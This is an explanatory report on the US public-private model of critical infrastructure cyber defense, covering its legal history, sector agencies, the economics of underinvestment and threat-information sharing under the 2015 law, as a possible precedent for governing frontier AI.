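# Critical infrastructure protection, the public–private model of cyber defense, and its fit to frontier AI

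## How private owners came to defend critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure protection means keeping power, water, telephone, banking and similar systems running through attacks and accidental failures. In the United States, most of this work falls to operators, the companies and public bodies that own or run the systems. The federal government advises them, passes on intelligence and, in certain sectors, can give them orders. Cyber defense follows the same pattern. A gas company, for example, monitors its own network rather than having the military do it. Officials built this public–private model over about thirty years. It is a possible precedent for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which private companies also build and run.

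### What counts as critical, and who owns it

The legal definition of critical infrastructure comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, which Congress passed as part of the USA PATRIOT Act shortly after the attacks of 11 September. The definition covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, public health or safety. Later statutes and presidential directives reuse this wording (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Whether an asset qualifies depends only on the consequences of losing it, regardless of who owns it or how likely an attack is.

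It also leaves open how much harm counts as "debilitating," which caused problems as soon as the government tried to list critical assets. The Department of Homeland Security had 160 key assets in its national database in 2003. After the department asked states for nominations, the database grew to 77,069 assets by 2006, including nuclear plants and dams but also petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately. A later, stricter program held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier, but officials and operators told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that the results were of little use to them.

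Directors of the FBI, senators and the *New York Times* have all repeated the claim that the private sector owns 85 percent of American critical infrastructure. In *Is It Really 85 Percent?*, Rosenzweig (2021), a former homeland security official, tried to trace the figure to its source. He found a federal emergency agency citing the Government Accountability Office, which cited the Department of Homeland Security, which provided no data. The earliest appearance that he and his correspondents could find was in the 2002 National Strategy for Homeland Security, which gives no source either. Two official studies from 1997 and January 2001 should have contained such a figure but do not.

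Three students at George Washington University, Azrilyant, Sidun and Dolashvili, later measured private ownership in three sectors (water, non-nuclear energy, and food and agriculture). As Peterson notes in a commentary on their paper, they measured it both by the share of companies in private hands and by the share of the population that private companies serve. The two measures can give very different results. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, quotes their finding that private owners hold 77 percent of the utilities in Florida but public utilities serve 92 percent of the people. Rosenzweig advised the students, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but the arithmetic does not depend on him. The 85 percent figure is a guess that came to be treated as fact. It is safe to say that companies own much of the infrastructure, in proportions that differ widely by sector. Ownership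 matters for policy because a town that runs its own waterworks answers to voters and relies on a tax base, so arguments about shareholders and profit do not apply to it.

### From the 1996 commission to the 2024 memorandum

The idea that an economy depends on a few critical facilities is older than computer networks. Between the world wars, British and American air theorists argued that bombers could win a war with relatively few resources by wrecking an enemy's industry. Allied planners then looked for the few plants whose loss would stop all the others, but they kept struggling to identify them because war economies were good at working around damage.

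In 1996 President Clinton set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection to study the country's "life support systems", with particular attention to attacks through computers. The commission reported in 1997, and Presidential Decision Directive 63, based partly on its report, followed in 1998. The directive told the government to eliminate any significant vulnerability of these systems within five years, a goal that nobody came near to meeting. It also told agencies to work with owners as partners and, as far as feasible, to avoid new regulation, an approach that lasted much longer. Owners would assess and reduce the risk to their own assets, while the government handled risk to the nation as a whole. The directive also encouraged each industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to exchange threat information.

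Progress was slow. In December 2000, a commission chartered by Congress found that the ISACs were "still embryonic" and that the national coordinator, a post created by Clinton's directive, had no authority over programs or budgets. After the attacks of September 2001, requested federal spending on infrastructure protection rose from $2.6 billion for 2002 to $12.2 billion for 2004, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. A new directive in 2003 replaced Clinton's and concentrated on listing assets and guarding them against terrorists. Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans in 2005, which made it hard to argue that terrorism was the main threat to plan for.

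President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21, of February 2013, reflected that lesson. It replaced the 2003 directive, set the goal of infrastructure that could withstand and recover from "all hazards", and dropped the instruction to compile lists of assets. It also defined the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors that agencies still use. In 2018 Congress gave the coordinating work to a dedicated body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

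President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 superseded the Obama directive in April 2024. It kept the sectors and much of the language about resilience, but partly returned to singling out the most important infrastructure by directing CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organizations whose failure could spread harm across the country. It also called on agencies to use their legal powers more assertively to bring companies up to minimum standards. Biden had earlier told Congress that he favored mandatory minimum cybersecurity requirements in every sector, but a presidential memorandum can only tell departments how to use the powers they already have. New powers over private companies have to come from Congress.

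### Sector agencies that can give orders and those that cannot

Each of the sixteen sectors has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency that works with the sector's operators, studies its risks and runs its joint meetings with industry. The Congressional Research Service lists these agencies as follows.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
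| Homeland Security with another department | Government facilities (with the General Services Administration); transportation (with Transportation) |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

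The title gives an agency duties but no power to regulate. Any power to compel companies comes from other statutes, and it varies even within one department. Homeland Security shares responsibility for the transportation sector, which includes pipelines, and its Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may issue binding directives to pipeline operators. For years the TSA preferred to work with the industry on voluntary standards. It began issuing binding directives in 2021, after criminals hit the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack disrupted retail gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

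Security oversight in the chemical sector went from mandatory to voluntary. CISA, which acts for the Department of Homeland Security in that sector, enforced antiterrorism standards at chemical facilities until the program's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. After that, CISA's inspectors could visit a plant only if its operator agreed.

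A sector can also have a strong regulator that is not its lead agency. Homeland Security leads the nuclear partnership, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes and enforces the rules for reactors, including security rules to protect them from attack. It is therefore easy to overestimate a lead agency's power by assuming that it regulates its sector.

### What operators defend against

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, equipment or their configuration. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of that weakness. Suppose a utility's remote-login server fails to check the length of the messages it receives. That failure is the vulnerability, and a program that takes control of the server by sending an overlong message is an exploit. The manufacturer can publish a patch, but the utility stays exposed until it installs the patch.

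Updates are hardest to install in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. Office computers can restart overnight, but a controller in a power station may have been running for twenty years, and its owner may have to stop the plant to update it. Operators have also connected many of these systems to their office networks for convenience, so an intruder with a clerk's password might be able to reach the equipment.

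Some intruders are spies, who steal information and generally want the victim's systems to keep working. Others prepare for sabotage by gaining access and keeping it, doing nothing visible until a crisis makes disruption worthwhile. The standard example is Volt Typhoon, the name that American officials and companies use for a group of hackers working for the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies published an advisory on the group's intrusions into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. It relied heavily on valid accounts and on administrative tools already in the network, so there was little malicious software for a scanner to find.

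The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a conflict. This is an inference about intentions, which China's government rejects, and the advisory described access to networks, not sabotage. The inference is still reasonable, because a water utility holds few secrets worth five years of patient effort. The utility is in an awkward position because its service has not suffered and its customers have noticed nothing, yet it is supposed to prevent damage that would come in a war between two governments.

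### What the 2026 strategies changed

The 2001 definition is still law, as are the duties of sector risk management agencies, which Congress included in the defense authorization act for 2021. Later directives replaced those of 1998 and 2013. The status of the 2024 memorandum is unclear, and it is hard to tell from outside whether agencies still treat its instructions as binding. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of it, with recommendations for revision or repeal due that September, but in February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine the review's outcome. The order also called for a strategy, which appeared in June 2026 and does not mention the memorandum.

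On 13 March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the legal framework that since 2006 had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses without holding open meetings. The industry councils may continue to meet, but without that assurance of confidentiality. In early 2026, the press reported that a replacement was in preparation.

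The first of the two new strategies was the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March. One of its six policy pillars is to harden the power grid, water utilities, hospitals and other infrastructure. Another is to lighten regulation, on the ground that cyber defense should not become "a costly checklist". The Congressional Research Service, in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026), observed that each pillar mirrors earlier policy and that the promised action plan was not released with the document. It did find one departure from the previous strategy, which called for companies to cooperate with government against hackers and to build safer products. The new strategy suggests that companies will take on the hackers themselves.

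That suggestion became a program in August. A presidential memorandum allows vetted companies to conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal organizations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (2026). Two federal program directors must approve each operation in writing, and a participating company must post a bond of at least $1 million. The directors may not approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury. The program's stated targets do not include hackers who work for a state, such as Volt Typhoon.

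The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, says the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and moves responsibility toward states, communities and industry, with federal reinforcement when a disruption exceeds their means. This shift is in tension with the March strategy, which expressly says that the states' role complements national efforts and does not replace them. The June strategy also plans a National Risk Register to rank dangers. In October, CISA took up both documents in its own strategy, *CISA 2030*. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the agency will concentrate on the systems whose loss would do most harm and on removing adversaries' footholds before they are used. It gave itself 180 days to set out how it will do this. None of the three strategies amends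 a statute, so they have so far mostly changed the direction of federal effort.

There are two competing views of what sort of problem this is. On one view, cyberspace is a shared vulnerability, because hospitals, banks and ministries around the world run much the same software. A flaw in it endangers all of them, and whoever gets it corrected protects everybody, including rivals. The 1998 directive, which aimed to eliminate vulnerabilities, took this view. On the other view, cyberspace is a battlefield, and the remedy is to find the enemy first and punish him. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), reads the March strategy as describing a domain of conflict, and Infosecurity Magazine, in *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), reports CISA's promise to move away from "passive defense".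 The March strategy holds both views. They conflict most plainly when somebody finds a new flaw, because a defender wants the manufacturer told at once, while an attacker may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Four questions help in assessing a protective arrangement, whether for a pipeline or a company that trains frontier AI models. The first is whom it covers. A national list that includes petting zoos is too broad, while one that relies on states to nominate assets may miss an important plant. The second is who checks that it works. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only one sector risk management agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for tracking whether its own efforts worked. The third is what happens when a company refuses. A chemical plant can decline CISA's security advice without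 penalty, but a pipeline company that ignores a Transportation Security Administration directive violates a binding order. The fourth is whether the arrangement lasts through political change. The 2001 statutory definition of critical infrastructure has survived every change of president since, but when Homeland Security ended its partnership council in March 2025, its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board ended too, according to the Congressional Research Service.

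## Deciding when owners need outside pressure

A company can run its security competently and still spend less on it than its customers would want. Its managers weigh spending on protection against the losses it would prevent for the company, but an attack on a power grid or a telephone network also costs other people money. Outside pressure can correct this underspending, though the kind of pressure that works depends on why the company underspends.

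### How much a company should spend for its own sake

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, if it counts only its own losses. Their model has these variables:

- *t* is the probability that someone attacks.
- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
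- *λ* is the money the company loses in a breach. The model combines *t* and *λ* into *L* = *tλ*, so the expected loss without new spending is *vL*.
- *z* is the new spending, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from *v* to *S(z, v)*.

The company's net benefit is [*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*, the expected loss it prevents minus what it spends. Each additional dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so the company should stop spending when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

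Suppose that *L* is $400,000, that every attack would succeed without new spending, and that *S* = *v*/(0.00001*z* + 1). Spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, so the company pays $100,000 and still expects to lose $200,000, a total of $300,000. Spending $200,000 cuts the chance only to a third and raises the total to about $333,000. The best amount is $100,000, or 25 percent of the original expected loss.

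Gordon and Loeb studied two families of breach function, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. They proved that for both families the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, and it is often much less. In the second family it can be zero for very weak systems, because protecting them costs more than it saves. An operator with a twenty-year-old controller may be in that position.

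The proof assumes that the company makes one decision about one threat and cannot affect how often attackers try. It also assumes that the company already has some security, so new spending has no start-up cost. Finally, it assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average losses and would not pay extra to avoid a rare disaster. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for other breach functions, and researchers are still extending the model, for example in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025).

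The 37 percent figure is a poor benchmark for a power grid. Gordon and Loeb assumed that losses are not catastrophic, and they wrote that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets". More importantly, *λ* includes only the company's own loss, so the company in the example stops spending at $100,000 whether a breach would harm nobody else or black out a city.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

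In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. It was in a suitcase that had been checked in at Malta and transferred between flights. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airline baggage as its main example of how a firm that takes precautions can still be harmed by a partner that doesn't, a problem that also affects computer networks.

Suppose two linked firms, such as a utility and a contractor with access to its network, each lose 1,000 if breached. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 probability of a direct breach. Protection removes that risk, but an unprotected partner can still infect the firm, with a probability of 0.1. A second breach adds no loss.

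If neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 from direct breaches. In the 80 percent of cases without a direct breach, it may be infected through its partner, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 80, for a total of 280. If only one firm protects itself, it pays for the protection and still expects to lose 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 through its partner, while the unprotected firm expects to lose only the 200 from direct breaches. If both protect themselves, each pays only for the protection. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

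| The firm's choice | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Protect, at a cost of 190 | 190 | 290 |
| Protect, at a cost of 250 | 250 | 350 |
| Do not protect | 200 | 280 |

If protection costs 190, a firm saves 10 by protecting itself when its partner is protected, but loses 10 by doing so when its partner is not. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone: both firms protect themselves, or neither does. Two firms can each be stuck with a cost of 280, when both would prefer 190, because each expects the other to do nothing.

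If protection costs 250, a firm does better without it whatever its partner does. Its expected cost is 200 rather than 250 if the partner protects, and 280 rather than 350 if the partner doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither firm protects and each expects to lose 280, though both would be better off if both paid 250. If protection costs 190, a promise to protect is enough, because a firm that trusts its partner to protect does better by protecting too. At 250, each firm would save 50 by breaking the promise, so somebody has to enforce it. A fine of more than 70 on unprotected firms would make protection cheaper whatever the partner does.

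The problem gets worse as networks grow. With two firms, each will protect itself regardless of what the other does if protection costs less than 180. With ten firms, where any unprotected one can infect all the rest, Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives a threshold of about 77, and the threshold approaches zero as the number of firms rises. A firm whose partners are all protected would still pay up to 200, so when protection costs between about 77 and 200, each of the ten firms' decisions depends on what it expects the others to do.

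The model treats the probabilities of attack as fixed, which suits malware that spreads at random better than it suits an intruder who picks targets. If protecting one firm sends the intruder to its neighbor, firms may even spend too much trying to be harder targets than each other.

### When customers bear the loss

An external cost is harm that a company's decision causes to others, so it does not appear in the company's own accounts. Suppose that customers lose another 1,000 whenever either of the two firms suffers a breach. With neither firm protected, each firm's customers expect to lose 280 on top of the firm's own 280. Protection is now worth up to 560 per firm to the firms and their customers combined, but the firms would agree to pay no more than 280 each. If protection costs 400 per firm, both firms would stay unprotected even if they cooperated perfectly.

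The best evidence on the size of such harm comes from NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 through a Ukrainian tax-accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine and stopped operations at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that the malware hit directly and traced the effect on their customers' profits. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies reported losing. The harm was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers.

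NotPetya also spread in the way Kunreuther and Heal described. Microsoft had already published a patch for one of the flaws the malware used, but the malware could infect an unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to move on to patched ones.

If customers' losses were four times the company's own in the Gordon–Loeb example, spending about $347,000 would be best for everyone together, but the company would still choose $100,000. The fourfold ratio comes from a single extreme attack on very large companies, so it should not be applied to ordinary breaches. Still, the example supports the view of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), that external costs may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private companies.

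### Misplaced liability and buyers who cannot judge security

The law can make an external cost larger or smaller by deciding who pays. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, compared fraud at cash machines across countries. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of liability, but it suggests that putting losses on the party able to prevent them can improve security without a larger budget.

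Buyers often cannot tell good security from bad. Anderson illustrates the consequence with a used-car market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000. A utility buying control software is in a similar position, and it usually has little claim against the vendor if the product fails.

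Independent testing could help, but only if the tester works for the buyer. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor chose and paid the testing laboratory. Anderson argued that vendors therefore looked for the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over certified products and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them, though disputes tend to arise in cases where it has failed.

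### What insurance, reputation and lawsuits can correct

An insurer that pays for breaches has reason to demand good security and to charge careless clients more. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes a 2017 statement in which the Department of Homeland Security hoped this would reduce successful attacks. Moral hazard works against this, because an insured company has less reason to be careful when somebody else pays.

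In the documented cases that Trout (2025) draws on in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, some insurers enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. Others underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only superficially. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. But he expects them to do this for frontier AI only if the government requires developers to buy carefully designed coverage. Such case studies show that insurance sometimes makes clients safer, but they don't show how often.

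Linked firms are a harder case. In the two-firm game, an insurer that covers only one firm saves 180 in expected claims when its client protects itself and the other firm does not, so it cannot afford a discount that would cover the 190 cost of protection. A single insurer for both firms could require both to protect themselves, which would save it 280 per firm.

Insurers also depend on their clients not all having losses at once. A flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of clients on the same day, whereas a fire in one city does not start fires in others. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites earlier research finding that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or unrelated, so one client's good year rarely offsets another's bad one.

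Insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. After NotPetya, they faced claims under property policies that had never mentioned cyberattacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) recounts that Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its insurers to explicitly include or exclude such losses in property treaty business by 2020. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers that standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Sabotage of a power grid by a foreign government would probably fall under that exclusion. An insurer that will not pay for such an attack has little financial reason to make its clients prepare for it.

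Reputation had some effect after NotPetya. Share prices fell by about 5 percent when affected companies disclosed the damage, and Crosignani and colleagues found that customers became more likely to replace affected suppliers. But households cannot switch water companies. Reputation also has no effect when nobody notices a failure, such as an intruder waiting quietly inside a network.

Lawsuits could in principle make companies pay for the harm they cause. If each firm in the game had to compensate the other for infections it caused, both would protect themselves at a cost of 250. In practice the victim has to prove where the infection came from, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that the Lockerbie investigators needed months of forensic work to trace one suitcase. The law may also limit who can claim. Under an old New York rule they cite, a person who carelessly set fire to a building owed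 damages to its owner but not to neighbors whose buildings caught fire. And a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives a small utility little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, and even less if its managers expect the government to rescue it.

### Which government action fits which failure

Better information helps when owners misjudge the threat or buyers cannot compare products. Gordon and Loeb admit that companies have no simple way to estimate their chances of an attack or a breach, and a government with intelligence on attackers can sometimes improve the estimate. It can also pay for product tests and publish the results. Better information does not help the two firms facing a cost of 250, because they already know all the numbers and still leave themselves unprotected.

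When the cost is 190, the firms need coordination. An industry association can make protection a condition of membership, or a government can bring the firms together so that each sees the other commit. Neither needs much power to punish, because each firm wants to comply if it trusts the other to do the same.

Liability works well for harm that a court can trace to one company with enough money to pay for it. The company can choose the cheapest way to prevent the harm, so officials do not need to understand its technology in detail. The cash-machine cases fit well because the bank ran the machines and could afford the refunds.

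A binding duty is needed when firms gain by breaking their promises and no association can stop them, or when the harm to outsiders is too large, too widely spread or too hard to trace for lawsuits to work. The harm from a long regional blackout would be all three. The regulator then has to judge which protections are worth their cost, and it can require too much or too little. In the example with customers, a duty that cost each firm 600 would waste 40 per firm.

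Some owners would comply with a duty but cannot afford to. If a regulator fines a small town's waterworks, the residents the rule is meant to protect pay the fine. Kunreuther and Heal show that a subsidy can change an owner's choice as effectively as a fine, so a binding duty on such owners may need to come with public funding.

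## Sharing threat information between companies and government

An operator that underestimates a threat may only need better information, and other companies often have it. An intruder who breaks into one utility tends to try the same tools on the next, so the first victim's findings could protect the others. But the first victim gains little by sharing its findings, and its lawyers can usually find reasons to advise against it. American policy has tried to make sharing easy and legally safe while keeping it voluntary.

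### From one breached company to the others

Suppose an analyst at an electric utility finds malicious software on an office computer. She records the internet address the software sends data to and calculates the file's hash, a short string that identifies the file. Both are threat indicators, technical signs of an attack that others can search for. Before sharing them, she removes the name of the employee who uses the computer, because federal law requires companies to remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

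She sends the indicators to the electricity industry's ISAC with a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far recipients may share information. Red limits it to the people she sends it to. Amber allows them to share it within their own organizations and with clients who need it, green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows anyone to publish it. The labels are a convention, so a recipient who ignores one loses the sender's trust but breaks no law. An overcautious label also hinders sharing, because the ISAC needs her permission to send an amber indicator to everybody.

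The ISAC's staff compare the indicators with other members' reports, remove the utility's name and alert the membership. To reach other sectors, the indicators can go to CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free feed that the Department of Homeland Security developed in 2016. The feed uses STIX, a standard machine-readable format for recording facts such as which address belongs to which malware, and TAXII, a protocol for sending those records between machines. CISA sorts the records into collections. According to the training company SANS, the public collection is open to every participant, while another is for organizations that sign a separate collaboration agreement. CISA also attaches a score giving its opinion of each indicator, so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. A water utility's software can then block a reported address and search old logs for contact with it.

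Most of the delay comes while people notice the intrusion, investigate it and decide what they may release, since machines can do the last steps in minutes. The Treasury's security center reported that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). In 2023, an organization outside the federal government told the Government Accountability Office that the FBI had briefed it roughly five months after identifying a threat. Attackers can change the addresses they use in an afternoon, so a five-month-old address mainly helps an operator find out whether the intruder has already been in its systems.

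### Who runs the sharing centers and who pays

Banks set up the financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, in 1999, a year after President Clinton's directive encouraged industries to form such bodies. It is a nonprofit governed by a board of its members and funded by their dues, which are higher for larger institutions. Its budget therefore doesn't depend on Congress. The center also has a direct reason to stay useful to banks, since they can stop paying.

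The Multi-State ISAC, operated by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, serves states, cities, counties, school districts and other public bodies, including some that run water systems. For years a federal agreement paid for its core services, and membership was free. The Department of Homeland Security ended that agreement on 30 September 2025, and the center began charging for membership. A large state can afford the dues, but a county with one IT technician may drop out. Its neighbors then lose whatever that technician would have reported, so the dues discourage reporting that benefits others. The argument for subsidizing a poor town's security also applies to its ISAC membership.

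CISA runs its own group, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 to make plans and share information with cloud providers, telephone companies, security firms and other partners. While an ISAC gathers companies that face similar threats, the collaborative seeks out companies that can see a lot of the internet, because a cloud provider may notice an attack on thousands of customers before any of them does. Companies join voluntarily, and CISA cannot order them to hand anything over.

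### What the 2015 law protects

Before Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies had several legal worries about sharing threat information. Customers might sue them for disclosing data, and antitrust enforcers might treat an exchange between competitors as collusion. Anything a company gave the government might reach a journalist through a Freedom of Information Act request, or a regulator looking for violations. The act addresses each of these concerns, though none completely.

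| The company's worry | What the law provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Courts must dismiss suits over sharing that follows the law's rules | Customers can still sue over the breach itself |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange threat information for cybersecurity purposes | Price-fixing and dividing up markets stay illegal |
| Disclosure | The public cannot obtain the shared information through records requests | The company's other records get no new protection |
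| Regulators | Agencies may not use the shared information to punish the company's lawful activities | Agencies can act on evidence from elsewhere and can draw on the information when they write security rules |

A company's legal protection depends on how it shares information as well as what it shares. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, notes that protection is stronger when information goes through designated Homeland Security channels, which shield the company from lawsuits over the sharing (CNAS, 2026). A manager who calls an FBI agent she knows may therefore have less protection than one who uses CISA's feed.

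The law covers threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a piece of malware. It does not cover some things a company might say after a breach, such as an admission that managers had ignored an audit. The law does not require companies to share information.

Privacy advocates feared in 2015 that the law would put personal data in government files. The inspectors general of seven federal departments and offices, who report jointly on the law every two years, found no known harm to privacy in 2023 or 2024. They relied largely on the agencies' own statements, although some auditors also tested samples for personal information.

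### Two lapses and a deadline on 11 December 2026

Congress set the law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes the dates from CISA's guidance. Congress ended both lapses with short extensions in funding bills, the second of which ran through 30 September 2026. Another stopgap then moved the expiry to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

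The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Wiley Connect). This helped companies that had shared threat information during the first lapse, but it came too late for any company whose lawyers had advised against sharing in October.

It is hard to tell how much sharing the lapses prevented. After the first expiry, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, predicted in American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* that other industries would probably pull back from sharing. A year later, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, saw little change. He told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that the uncertainty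 had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Because Daniel works with companies that already share, he can more easily see whether they stopped than how many others never started.

The main proposal for a long renewal is section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill, which would extend the law through 2035. It would also add a definition of artificial intelligence, update the government's sharing procedures and require the government to maintain a real-time capability for sharing indicators, MeriTalk reports. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. On 14 July, a Senate motion to end debate on whether to take up that chamber's version had failed by 50 votes to 46. Democrats opposed the motion, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's total cost, which are unrelated to threat sharing. These were still the most recent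 votes as of 23 November.

Separate renewal bills must get past Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment that bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to CISA's attempts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Paul's complaint concerns real conduct by the agency, but the 2015 law deals with technical signs of attack, and renewing it would give CISA no authority over posts.

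Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so Paul will lose the chair. The law expires before then unless Congress acts.

Daniel wants the law renewed unchanged for a few years, to give Congress time to rewrite it for AI. He thinks its definitions could already cover much of what defenders need, but he would like to add cases such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses an AI model's answers to train an imitation of it.

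### A place for officials and companies to talk

Companies and government can share threat indicators automatically, but they need to meet to plan how to keep gas flowing during an attack. The Federal Advisory Committee Act complicates this planning because it generally requires open meetings and public records when an outside group gives a federal agency collective advice. Until Homeland Security closed it in March 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let industry and government develop joint recommendations outside those requirements, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains.

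The size of the gap depends on how broadly one reads the Act. It applies to advice from a group, so officials could still call a single utility or brief a roomful of them, and the 2015 law still kept the indicators they exchanged out of public records. On a narrow reading, companies lost a convenient forum but little legal protection. But a sector council mostly agrees on priorities and recommends them to the government, and a cautious lawyer might keep a client away from any meeting where that could happen. The 2015 law also lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, which left companies without the council or the law during that time.

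On 1 July 2026, Homeland Security published a notice creating a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Its councils, organized by sector, region and industry, will give the Homeland Security secretary group advice through CISA's director, according to a summary of the notice in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026). The Act covers this kind of advice, so how freely companies are willing to speak will depend on how far the new body can keep its meetings closed. Closed meetings would not protect companies from lawsuits. For that they need the 2015 law, which does not cover a general discussion of which substations matter most.

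### What the automated feed has carried

Homeland Security received 1,052,596 indicators and defensive measures through the automated feed in 2023 and 10,281,582 in 2024, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. Almost all the growth came from one company, which supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal collection.

A single contributor had affected the volume of sharing before. The Record, citing an audit by Homeland Security's inspector general, reported that the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 between 2020 and 2022 and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. CISA attributed part of the drop to one federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The auditors also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organizations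 that contribute data. In 2024, after the volume had recovered, the number of users was still 65 percent below its 2020 peak.

The tenfold increase did not occur at every agency. The Energy Department's count of indicators rose from 180,790 to 274,972, while the Justice Department's fell from 184,310 to 123,172. The Commerce Department received indicators but did not count them.

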